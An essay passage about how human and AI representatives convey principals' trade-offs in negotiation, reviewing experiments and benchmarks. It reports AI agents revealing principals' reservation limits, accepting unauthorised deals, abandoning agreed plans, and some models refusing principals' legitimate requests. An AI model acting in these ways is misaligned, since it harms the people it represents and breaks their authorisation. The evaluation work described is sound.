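The broker ranks the options for both issues correctly but treats area and hours as equally important when area matters more to her, so he gets two of the three rankings right. Each of his two weights is off by 10 points, for an error of 20. They agree that 100 square metres is worth half of the weight for area, so area adds no further error. But 65 hours is worth half of her weight for hours and four-fifths of his. Multiplying this difference of 0.3 by her weight of 40 adds 12 points, which brings his total error to 32.

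A broker can get every ranking right and still choose the wrong lease. Suppose another broker scores 100 square metres at 30 points, 140 square metres at 80, 65 hours at 10 and 85 hours at 20. All his rankings match the owner's. He gives 80 points to a lease with 140 square metres and the shortest hours, and 50 to one with 100 square metres and the longest hours. The owner's own scores for these leases are 60 and 70, so she would choose the second.

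### What the representatives got wrong

Only 21.8 per cent of the musician's representatives got all five rankings right with circles, and 22.4 per cent did with bars. The average share of correct rankings was 63.8 per cent with circles and 65.2 per cent with bars, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. About 7 per cent of representatives got none right.

Between 70 and 80 per cent of representatives correctly ranked the options for concerts, royalties and the bonus, where the musician always wanted more or always wanted less. Fewer did so for songs, where the best number was 14 and 15 was worse. Representatives had the most trouble ranking the issues themselves, which only 34.5 per cent did correctly in 2015 and 28 per cent in 2016.

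The exercise made this last ranking unusually hard. Two issues were equally important, so giving one even a single point more than the other counted as a mistake. The scoring form also listed the last two issues in a different order from the description, and many students apparently failed to notice. A better form would probably have prevented some of these errors. Some students seem to have been careful throughout and others careless, because more of them got all five rankings right than the roughly one in ten expected if errors had been spread evenly.

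Some errors in points came from the circles themselves, which can be read by radius or by area. If a principal draws one issue's circle with twice the radius of another's, it has four times the area, so a representative who compares radii will split 100 points 67 to 33, and one who compares areas will split them 80 to 20. The researchers therefore checked the 2015 score sheets against both readings, and the students' points were closer to the radii. Bars don't have this ambiguity, and among representatives who got every ranking right, those who had seen bars made significantly smaller errors in points than those who had seen circles, whichever reading the researchers used.

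Rounding is another likely source of error. *Representative Decision-Making and the Propensity to Use Round and Sharp Numbers* (Kersten, Roszkowska and Wachowicz) found that representatives working from bars and text tended to enter round numbers. This usually changes a score by only a point or two, but it can erase a ranking. If two issues deserve 27 and 23 points, a representative who rounds both to 25 makes them equal. *Fuzzy Representation of Principal's Preferences in Inspire Negotiation Support System* (Piasecki, Roszkowska and colleagues, 2021) proposes giving the circles fuzzy scores, which allow for imprecision, instead of exact numbers.

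In a later analysis of Inspire negotiations, the representatives' goals, such as learning something or winning a good contract, also directly affected how accurately they recorded the principal's preferences. Their style of thinking affected accuracy only through those goals.

How accurately a representative conveys a principal's preferences also depends on the method used to express them. *Expressing Preferences in a Principal-Agent Task* (2001) compares choosing between options, rating them, and matching, in which the representative fills in a value that makes two options equally good. Choosing overweighted bad levels the most, perhaps because representatives ruled out any option with the worst level on some issue. Matching took longest and seemed hardest, but it had little bias apart from overweighting the issue on which representatives filled in the value. Similar distortions appear when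 people state their own preferences, so the principal's errors and the representative's can add up.

### From the score sheet to the contract

A wrong score sheet can make a representative misread the other side. Suppose the landlord offers the first broker 140 square metres with 45 hours, then changes the offer to 100 square metres with 65 hours. The offer has risen from 50 to 65 by the broker's points, so he sees a concession and may give something in return, even though it has fallen from 60 to 50 by the owner's points.

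The researchers checked every move in the student negotiations this way. With bars, representatives who had at least four rankings right interpreted 86.4 per cent of moves as their principal would have, against 81.9 per cent for those with two or three right, a difference that could be due to chance. With circles measured by area, the figures were 93 and 83 per cent, a significant difference. Those with at most one ranking right generally did worse. In 2016, representatives with two or three rankings right scored offers with an average error of about 13 per cent of an offer's value, about twice that of the most accurate group.

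The final contracts differed less. By the principals' own scores, the most accurate representatives got significantly better contracts than the least accurate, but the differences between neighbouring groups were mostly insignificant. Five of the 240 possible contracts made up half of all agreements in 2015 and about 60 per cent in 2016, so representatives with quite different score sheets often signed the same contract. The result also depended on the other side, who could be a tough bargainer or have an inaccurate score sheet too. Accuracy wasn't assigned at random, so the students who read the description carefully may also have bargained more carefully.

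The drawings did affect what representatives believed they had achieved. With circles, they generally valued their agreements more highly than their principals would have, while with bars they showed no significant bias in either direction. A principal relying on the representative's report would therefore sometimes have overvalued the contract.

Wachowicz and Roszkowska looked at what would happen if a mediator used both sides' score sheets to suggest a fair contract. They pooled 353 pairs of representatives who had reached agreement. Only 23 per cent of the musician's representatives and 31 per cent of the company's got every ranking right. Both representatives did so in 32 pairs. For these pairs, Wachowicz and Roszkowska calculated the *Nash bargaining solution*, here the contract with the highest product of the two sides' scores. The score sheets led to the same contract as the principals'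 true preferences in only nine pairs.

Most of the other suggestions fell only slightly short of the best possible contract. The average product of the principals' true scores was 6,101, about 4 per cent below the maximum of 6,384. But in six pairs, the mediator could have improved the suggested contract for one principal without making it worse for the other.

### Does it help to hand over the numbers?

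In an earlier Inspire experiment, published in 2010, Gregory Kersten and colleagues gave some representatives only words and pictures and gave others the principal's numbers as well. Among those with numbers, the ones who used Inspire's scoring tools reached significantly better outcomes than those without them. Among those without numbers, the tools made no difference, probably because they only add up the points a representative enters and can't correct wrong ones.

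For representatives without numbers, Kersten and colleagues also compared each agreement's value on the representative's score sheet with its value to the principal. The differences were normally distributed with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 15.45 points, so about a third of the agreements were worth at least 15 points more or less to the principal than the representative thought. Suppose a broker with errors of this size scores a lease at 60 when no deal is worth 50. If his errors are unrelated to his scores, there is about a one-in-four chance that the lease is worse for the owner than no deal.

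A principal who has reliable numbers should therefore give them to the representative, who then only has to copy them. If she has none, the representative can instead rank a few complete offers and let software work out the points. Wachowicz and Roszkowska (2022) tested this in two experiments in *Can holistic declaration of preferences improve a negotiation offer scoring system?*. Ranking offers did worse than entering points directly, unless the researchers chose the example offers in advance. A version that combined chosen examples with some direct rating and let users revise the result produced better score sheets, but users had mixed opinions of it.

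The principal could also check the score sheet before the talks. For instance, Inspire could draw the representative's points as bars, so the musician could quickly see that 15 songs scored higher than 14. None of the students had a principal who could do this, so the experiments may exaggerate the errors that would remain in practice. A professional broker might also do better than a student working for a grade, but might fill gaps in the instructions with other clients' preferences.

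### Interactions had nowhere to go

All the experiments on the recording contract assumed that the principals' preferences were additive, and the score sheet could only record additive preferences. A broker who understood that the café owner wants a terrace only with evening opening would still have had to give the terrace a single number of points. Ranking complete offers wouldn't have helped him either, because the software in the 2022 study fitted an additive score to the rankings. The experiments show that people lose information when they pass on additive preferences, but not how much of an interaction they would lose.

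The students' trouble with songs suggests that preferences about a terrace might be even harder to remember. The students had to remember one ranking that rose and then fell, while the broker must remember two opposite rankings and which one applies. But he might find "no terrace unless we open in the evening" easier to remember than a set of bars. Nobody in these experiments had to pass on such a condition.

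Testing this would require a different measure, because the terrace has no single correct ranking to compare with the broker's. *Kendall's tau* avoids the problem by comparing complete offers. It counts the pairs of offers that two people rank in the same order, subtracts the pairs they rank in opposite orders, and divides the result by the total number of pairs. *Analyzing the concordance of principals' preference representation by agents* (Wachowicz, Roszkowska and colleagues, 2021) used it with 141 Polish students who had seen the company's preferences as circles. Across all 240 contracts, tau was between 0.79 and 0.91, so roughly nine pairs in ten or more were in the right order. But these figures compare the principal with two groups of students, and combining the students' points may have hidden individual mistakes.

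Unlike the measures based on separate issues, tau works when preferences are non-additive. The owner is comparing four leases, with or without a terrace and with or without evening opening, which form six pairs. She ranks the lease with both first, then evening opening alone, then neither, then the terrace alone. A broker who remembers that she wants the terrace only with evening opening can order all six pairs as she does and score 1. A broker who gives the terrace and evening opening separate points and adds them can score at most 0.67, because the terrace's points can't raise a lease's total with evening opening and lower it without.

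## Do AI agents make the trade-offs their principals would make?

An AI agent can make the same mistakes as a broker, and some that are particular to AI agents. Suppose the café owner wants a terrace only if she can open in the evening, and her agent signs a lease with a terrace and a five o'clock closing time. The agent may have had the *wrong preference model*, with the terrace recorded as an advantage in every lease. It may have had the right model and *applied it wrongly*, overlooking her condition when it compared two leases. It may have *drifted*, following her preferences at first but working from the landlord's latest proposal thirty messages later. Or it may have *capitulated* because the landlord insisted. An agent under pressure can also *disclose* too much, for example by telling the landlord the worst lease she would accept.

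Each failure needs a different remedy. Asking the owner more questions can correct a wrong model but doesn't help an agent that forgets her answers. The signed lease doesn't show which failure occurred, but a record of the agent's scores may. If its stored function gives the terrace with early closing 0.2 and the plain lease 0.4, the model was right and something went wrong later. If the function gives them 0.35 and 0.25, as the best-fitting sum did, the agent followed a wrong model.

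### Programs that calculate and models that read

Older negotiating programs store the principal's preferences as a utility function and use it to score every offer. Unless its code has a bug, such a program applies the function correctly every time. Given the café formula, it will score the balanced lease at 0.375 and the lopsided one at 0.325 throughout the negotiation. It can still lose value if the function is wrong or if it bargains badly.

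Robu and Klein note that most tracks of the international Automated Negotiating Agents Competition use linear additive utility functions, which leave out interactions between issues, although some work on interdependent issues has begun.

An agent built on a language model may instead reread the owner's instructions for each offer, so it might apply her condition about the terrace in one message and ignore it in the next.

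Researchers can check whether an agent makes its principal's trade-offs by giving it exact preferences and requiring it to state its offers in a fixed format. *Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues* (2026) does this for a job negotiation over issues such as salary, signing bonus, holiday and start date. Each agent receives a private table of payoffs, and each turn includes a message and a complete proposed contract. The researchers wrote the tables themselves, and the payoffs add up across issues, so the agents have to find good trades between issues but never have to consider how one issue changes the value of another.

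### With the formula in the prompt

*When LLM Agents Negotiate* gives the agents the payoff formulas in their prompts, which nearly rules out a wrong preference model. A buyer and a seller take turns proposing a quantity and a payment, and only the buyer has private information about demand. Nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba conducted 9,840 of these negotiations. The study compares them with a *perfect Bayesian equilibrium*, in which neither side could do better by changing its strategy, given what it can infer from the other's offers.

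Agreeing to a contract that loses money is a clear sign that an agent has misapplied its formula, since walking away would have been better. Models in the least capable of three tiers agreed to contracts that lost money for one side in 19.2 per cent of negotiations, compared with 0.6 per cent for the middle tier and zero for the top tier. A program that checked the profit before each acceptance would have stopped these deals.

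The agents also bargained for too long, taking 2.98 rounds on average, against 1.25 in the equilibrium. Without losses from delay, they would have captured 95.4 per cent of the maximum joint profit, but delay reduced their profit by between 21 and 34 per cent of that maximum, depending on how patient the parties were.

These results are encouraging for the strongest models, but the task was probably easier than the café owner's. Profit from such a contract is normally an amount that depends on the quantity, plus or minus the payment. If the study's formulas have this form, quantity and payment don't interact, and only delay changes what the rest of the contract is worth. The researchers also defined the payoffs, and no real buyer or seller judged the contracts.

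Agents with the same instructions divided the profit differently depending on which company had made them. When models bargained with copies of themselves, the buyer's average share was 40 per cent for OpenAI's models, 50 per cent for Google's and 70 per cent for Alibaba's. The café owner's result could therefore depend on which company's model she uses, and questioning her about her preferences would not reveal that.

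The patience level set in each agent's prompt had the strongest influence on the division, accounting for 90 per cent of the variation that the design explained. A principal can choose any level, regardless of how much delay actually harms her, so the level that gets her the best deal may not be the true one. If the café owner has to move by Friday, she may want an agent that bargains as if it had all month. The agent should still use her real deadline when deciding whether to accept an offer.

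### Losing track during the talks

*Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard* (Yao, Zou and Hawkins, 2026) reports the closest test of language models on interacting issues. Two agents share a supply of resources such as wood, stone and gold, and each has private projects that need particular mixtures. For example, a project might turn 3 wood and 2 stone into 50 points. Wood without stone is worth nothing to that project, so the two are complements. Adding up 10 points per unit would correctly value that mixture at 50, but it would also give 50 points to five units of wood, which are worth nothing to the project.

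In each round, each agent can send up to five messages, and then both choose their purchases at the same time. If they request more of a resource in total than is available, both get nothing. Claude 4.5 Sonnet, GPT-5 mini and Qwen 3.5 Flash played 720 four-round games, against copies of themselves and against one another.

Yao and colleagues used only scenarios that every model had solved alone, on the first attempt, when it could see both sides' projects. Failures in the games therefore can't come simply from an inability to do the arithmetic. But the study can't show how often models working alone misapply interacting preferences, because it discarded the scenarios in which they did.

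The two agents earned an average of 63.2 per cent of the best possible joint reward when their goals conflicted most, and 87.2 per cent when both could have their best result at once. Without messages, these figures were only 18.0 and 56.8 per cent. Even with messages, 15.7 per cent of rounds ended with the agents asking for too much and earning nothing.

Some of these rounds followed an apparent agreement. Sometimes an agent proposed a split and then worked out its purchases without referring to it. In other cases, the other side accepted the agent's plan, but the agent switched to an allocation that seemed to give it more. A language model labelled the transcripts and found abandoned agreements in 41.7 per cent of the rounds with excess demand. Its labels are rough, since they agreed only moderately with human labels on a sample of 40 rounds.

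The agents also stuck to poor plans. In games that kept the same projects, some rounds went through but fell short of the best result, and 29.2 per cent of these repeated the previous allocation. In 12.5 per cent of all rounds, the agents asked for equal amounts of a shared resource, and nearly half of these rounds also fell short. The two sides need different mixtures, which an equal split does not provide, even though it looks fair.

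Yao and colleagues repeated the games between Qwen 3.5 Flash and GPT-5 mini, this time showing both agents all the projects at the start. The average reward rose from 79.6 to 85.3 per cent of the maximum, and equal splits that wasted value almost disappeared. But the share of rounds with the best allocation didn't improve, abandoned agreements were nearly as common as before, and the agents became twice as likely to repeat a poor allocation.

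If the café owner's agent behaved like this, it could know that she wants the terrace only with evening opening and still settle on the landlord's first plan. Scoring the final lease against her original instructions, rather than the conversation, would guard against this. But the study doesn't measure how well each agent served its own side. Its score is the pair's joint reward, which an agent can raise by giving up something its own side wanted. The researchers set the rewards, and no human principal judged the result.

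### Keeping to a limit

*Faithful Delegates?* (Liu, 2026) tests whether agents stay within what a principal has authorised. Its benchmark, SovereignNegotiation-Bench, has 1,764 scenarios about matters such as refunds, medical bills and rental deposits. The principal is a simple program that gives the agent a reservation value, a higher threshold above which the agent may accept without asking, and private facts to protect. The agent must ask before accepting an offer that falls between the two values. In 30 per cent of the scenarios, the principal raises its reservation value at the third turn.

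An agent achieves *faithful success* if it reaches an agreement within its instructions when one is possible, or walks away when none is, without exceeding its authority or revealing anything it should protect. In Liu's final test of 1,435 scenarios, 17 open-weight models achieved this between 6 and 75 per cent of the time, with Google's Gemma-4-26B-A4B doing best.

A program that followed fixed rules reached 92 per cent. It shared harmless evidence, never revealed its limit and asked for approval when it had to. Liu wrote it with some knowledge of how the scenarios were built, so its score shows what is possible but isn't a fair comparison. Following rules exactly doesn't help if the rules are poor, and a program that never made a concession reached only 13 per cent.

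Most models revealed the principal's limit more often than they accepted a deal below it. Depending on the model, 1 to 26 per cent of episodes ended in a deal below the limit, and the agent revealed the limit in 2 to 80 per cent. In one episode, the principal wanted a credit of at least $145 from her internet provider. The provider offered $140, and her agent asked for $165 but threatened a formal complaint unless the credit was "at or above $145". The provider paid exactly $145.

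Liu measures the cost as a share of the possible gain,

(v − r) / (v* − r),

where v is the value of the deal, r the reservation value and v* the best value that a faithful agent could get. The rule-following program averaged 0.70. When Liu added one sentence that revealed its limit, every agreement fell to exactly that limit, for a score of 0. In the same test with two language models, the sentence lowered the score by about 0.3 where they still reached a deal and hadn't already revealed the limit themselves. The other side in these tests always exploits a revealed limit in full, which Liu notes is harsher than current language models usually are.

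But an agent can't keep everything secret and still find a good deal. In Yao and colleagues' games, agents earned more when each knew what the other was trying to build. The café owner's agent may have to say that she wants the terrace and evening opening together, or the landlord may never offer the pair, but it doesn't have to reveal the worst lease she would accept.

Some agents also failed to adjust when the principal changed her mind. After she raised her minimum, 13 per cent of agreements met only the old one. This change was simple, since the agent only had to replace one number with another. It would be harder to track how a landlord's concession on hours changes the value of every other term.

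Pressure from the other side explains only part of the failure. When the other side was cooperative, the models' average rate of faithful success was 38 per cent. It fell to 30 per cent when the other side started with a very low offer and conceded slowly, and to 29 per cent when it claimed that its offer was final. False deadlines and invented company rules made almost no difference.

Liu also tested a safeguard on one model, Qwen3.5-9B, using code to check every binding step against the principal's instructions. This removed nearly all unauthorised agreements but didn't significantly raise faithful success, because the code didn't check the agent's messages and so couldn't stop disclosures. The café owner's agent could likewise use her utility function to reject bad leases, but it would need a separate check on what it tells the landlord.

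Liu tested models with up to 120 billion parameters and turned off extended reasoning or kept it low, so the strongest commercial models might do considerably better. More importantly for the café owner, each scenario in the benchmark depends on a single number, the value of the offer. The agent never has to weigh one issue against another, so even a score of 100 per cent would not show that it can make such trade-offs.

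Two other benchmarks focus on disclosure and pressure. *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* presents 75 tasks, including one in which a buyer tries to learn the lowest price a car's owner would accept. It reports results for 13 models on a core set of 36 tasks. Nine models failed their principal in fewer than 20 per cent of these tests. Three failed in more than half, mostly because they refused the principal's legitimate requests. When Liu gave Qwen3.5-9B a set of loyalty instructions from this work, the model broke fewer duties, but the share of scenarios in which it reached agreement fell from 59 to 26 per cent.

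*Loyal Agents* also tests whether misleading evidence changes an agent's decisions. GPT-5.5 changed its financial recommendations in response to invented endorsements and false urgency, even though it knew how much cash the user needed to keep available. This comes closer to a wrong trade-off, because the agent gave up something the user needed for something that only looked attractive. Both benchmarks use invented principals, and neither tests whether an agent combines several issues as a real person would.

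### How well people write instructions

Real principals differ in how well they tell an agent what they want. In *Agentic Interactions*, Imas, Lee and Misra (2025) studied an experimental market in which people wrote instructions for AI agents that bought or sold cars for them. If anything, people's results varied more than when they negotiated with each other directly, even though the same technology bargained for everyone.

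The principals' gender and personality helped to predict the results, although the agents had no information about either. Some of these differences were the reverse of those in negotiations between people. Principals also varied in their ability to write instructions that align an agent with their own goals, which the researchers call *machine fluency*. Notes on a talk about *Agentic Interactions* (2025) contrast weak instructions, such as a strict minimum or maximum price, with richer ones. The paper's abstract, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Agentic interactions* (2025), also warns of a new *specification hazard*.

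Interactions between issues probably make fluency more important. Suppose two café owners have the same preferences, but one writes "a terrace, but only if we can open in the evening" and the other writes "a terrace and long hours". If the landlord insists on early closing, the first owner's agent takes the plain lease, worth 0.4, while the second owner's agent may take the one with the terrace, worth 0.2. A sale of one car gives people little reason to write such conditions, so the experiment can't show how many would remember to include them.

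The effect of the instructions' style is less clear. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (2025) reports on a large competition between AI agents. The competition included 182,812 negotiations and 286 prompt authors, according to *When LLM Agents Negotiate*. Warm agents reached more deals and gained more value, while long conversations more often ended without agreement. These are correlations, so warmth may not have caused the better results.

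### Trading for real people

In Anthropic's Project Deal, AI agents traded people's real possessions without consulting them during the bargaining. The 69 agents made 186 deals, worth just over $4,000 in total. One agent bought its principal a snowboard identical to one he already had. The two snowboards are substitutes, so the second was presumably worth little to him. The agent had correctly judged what he liked, but missed that the second snowboard's value depended on his owning the first. The interviews about people's preferences lasted less than ten minutes and often produced little detail, so the mistake looks like the result of a wrong preference model rather than poor bargaining.

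Anthropic ran the market four times in parallel. In two of the runs, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, the company's most capable model at the time. In the other two, each participant had an even chance of getting the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. On average, Opus sold the same item for $2.68 more than Haiku did and bought it for $2.45 less. The median price was $12.

The participants then ranked the four sets of purchases and sales from best to worst, before they knew which set was real. Because each person ranked whole sets, the rankings could reflect any interactions between items, such as a bicycle being worth more with a helmet. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred the Opus result and 11 the Haiku result. With so few people, the difference could easily be due to chance.

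Of these studies, this comparison comes closest to asking principals whether an agent made the right trade-offs. But AI agents produced all four options, and no one had measured the participants' preferences in advance. If the agents all overlooked the same interaction between issues, the participants had no better option to choose. The participants were also volunteers from Anthropic's own staff.

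Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026) did measure its participants' preferences. Employees in six offices each brought in a book and talked with Claude for five minutes about what they liked to read, and an agent then traded the book for another one. Each participant also ranked ten books, and Anthropic compared this ranking with the agent's. The two rankings agreed on 61 per cent of pairs (a Kendall's tau of 0.22), where guessing would give 50 per cent. The students who negotiated the recording contract did far better, but they had a full description of what their principal wanted and didn't have to infer it from a short conversation.

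The company concluded that the market fell short mainly because agents lacked information about their principals, not because they traded badly. It also reran each market dozens of times with different models and instructions, and found that the choice of model affected the results more than the instructions did. Project Deal had similarly found no significant benefit from telling an agent to bargain aggressively. Instructions about *what* a person wants could still be important, because an agent can pick the wrong book whatever its bargaining style.

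A book is a single item, so Project Swap didn't test how agents handle combinations. No one had to say, for example, that they would enjoy either of two similar thrillers but not both.

| Study | Was utility additive? | Who defined it? | Did a real person judge the result? |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues* | Yes | Researchers | No |
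| *When LLM Agents Negotiate* | Probably, apart from delay | Researchers | No |
| Yao and colleagues | No, because projects need mixtures | Researchers | No |
| Liu | Only one value per offer | Researcher | No |
| Project Deal | Not measured, but items could interact | Participants | Yes, by ranking four sets |
| Project Swap | Only one book per person | Participants | Yes, by ranking ten books |

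None of these studies measures a real person's non-additive preferences, has an agent negotiate using them, and then asks the person to judge the deal.

### The experiment that would settle it

An experiment could do all three with a real prize, such as an evening out. The participant's agent would negotiate with a ticket seller over the number of tickets, the time of the show, childcare and a taxi home. These issues interact differently for different people. A parent may want a late show only if it comes with childcare, while a student may have no use for childcare at any hour. A second ticket is worth little to someone who would rather go alone. Because preferences differ in these ways, a language model couldn't predict everyone's by guessing what people usually want.

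Each participant would first have an ordinary conversation with the agent. Separately, the researchers would ask her to choose between complete packages, and would use the 50-50 question to look for interactions between issues. The agent would never see these answers. The researchers would repeat some questions to measure how consistent she is. If she chooses against her own preference one time in ten, she will give the same answer twice only 82 per cent of the time, and even an agent that knew her preferences perfectly would match only 90 per cent of her choices.

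The researchers would then have several agents negotiate for her. One would be a language model that rereads the conversation before each offer. Another would turn the conversation into a utility function with interaction terms and let a program use it to evaluate offers. A third would do the same with an additive function. The fourth would be a program using a function fitted to the answers that the other agents never saw, so that the researchers could measure how much of any shortfall came from the conversation. The seller would be a program with fixed rules, as in Liu's benchmark, so that every agent faced the same opponent and the researchers knew which packages it would have accepted.

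Finally, the participant would see the agents' deals in random order and without labels, alongside other packages that the seller would have accepted and the option of no deal. She would pick one option and receive it. Asking her only to approve one agent's deal, without seeing the others, would be a weaker test.

If the seller's best offer is the same under an additive function and a non-additive one, all the agents will bring it back, and the choice between packages won't distinguish the models. The researchers would therefore set the seller's rules so that it often accepts a package such as the terrace without evening opening, but resists granting both.

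The experiment would also need many more people than the 28 in Project Deal's comparison. If 60 per cent of people preferred the non-additive agent's deal to the additive agent's, about 190 participants would have to choose between the two deals to give an 80 per cent chance of detecting the preference at the usual 5 per cent significance level. If the two agents reached the same deal for half of the participants, the experiment would need about 380.

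The records would help researchers tell the five kinds of failure apart. Comparing the agent's function with the participant's hidden answers would reveal a wrong preference model. Comparing the agent's decisions with its own function would reveal misapplication. Researchers could test for drift by having the agent rank the same packages before and after the talks. They could test for disclosure by replaying the negotiation without the sentence that gave information away, and for capitulation by replaying it without the seller's pressure.

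The researchers should assign agents at random rather than let participants choose whether to have one. In *Choose Your Agent* (2026), people could get help from an AI adviser, a coach or a delegate that acted for them. They preferred the adviser, although groups gained most when the delegate was available. Participants who choose to delegate might be those whose preferences are easiest to explain.
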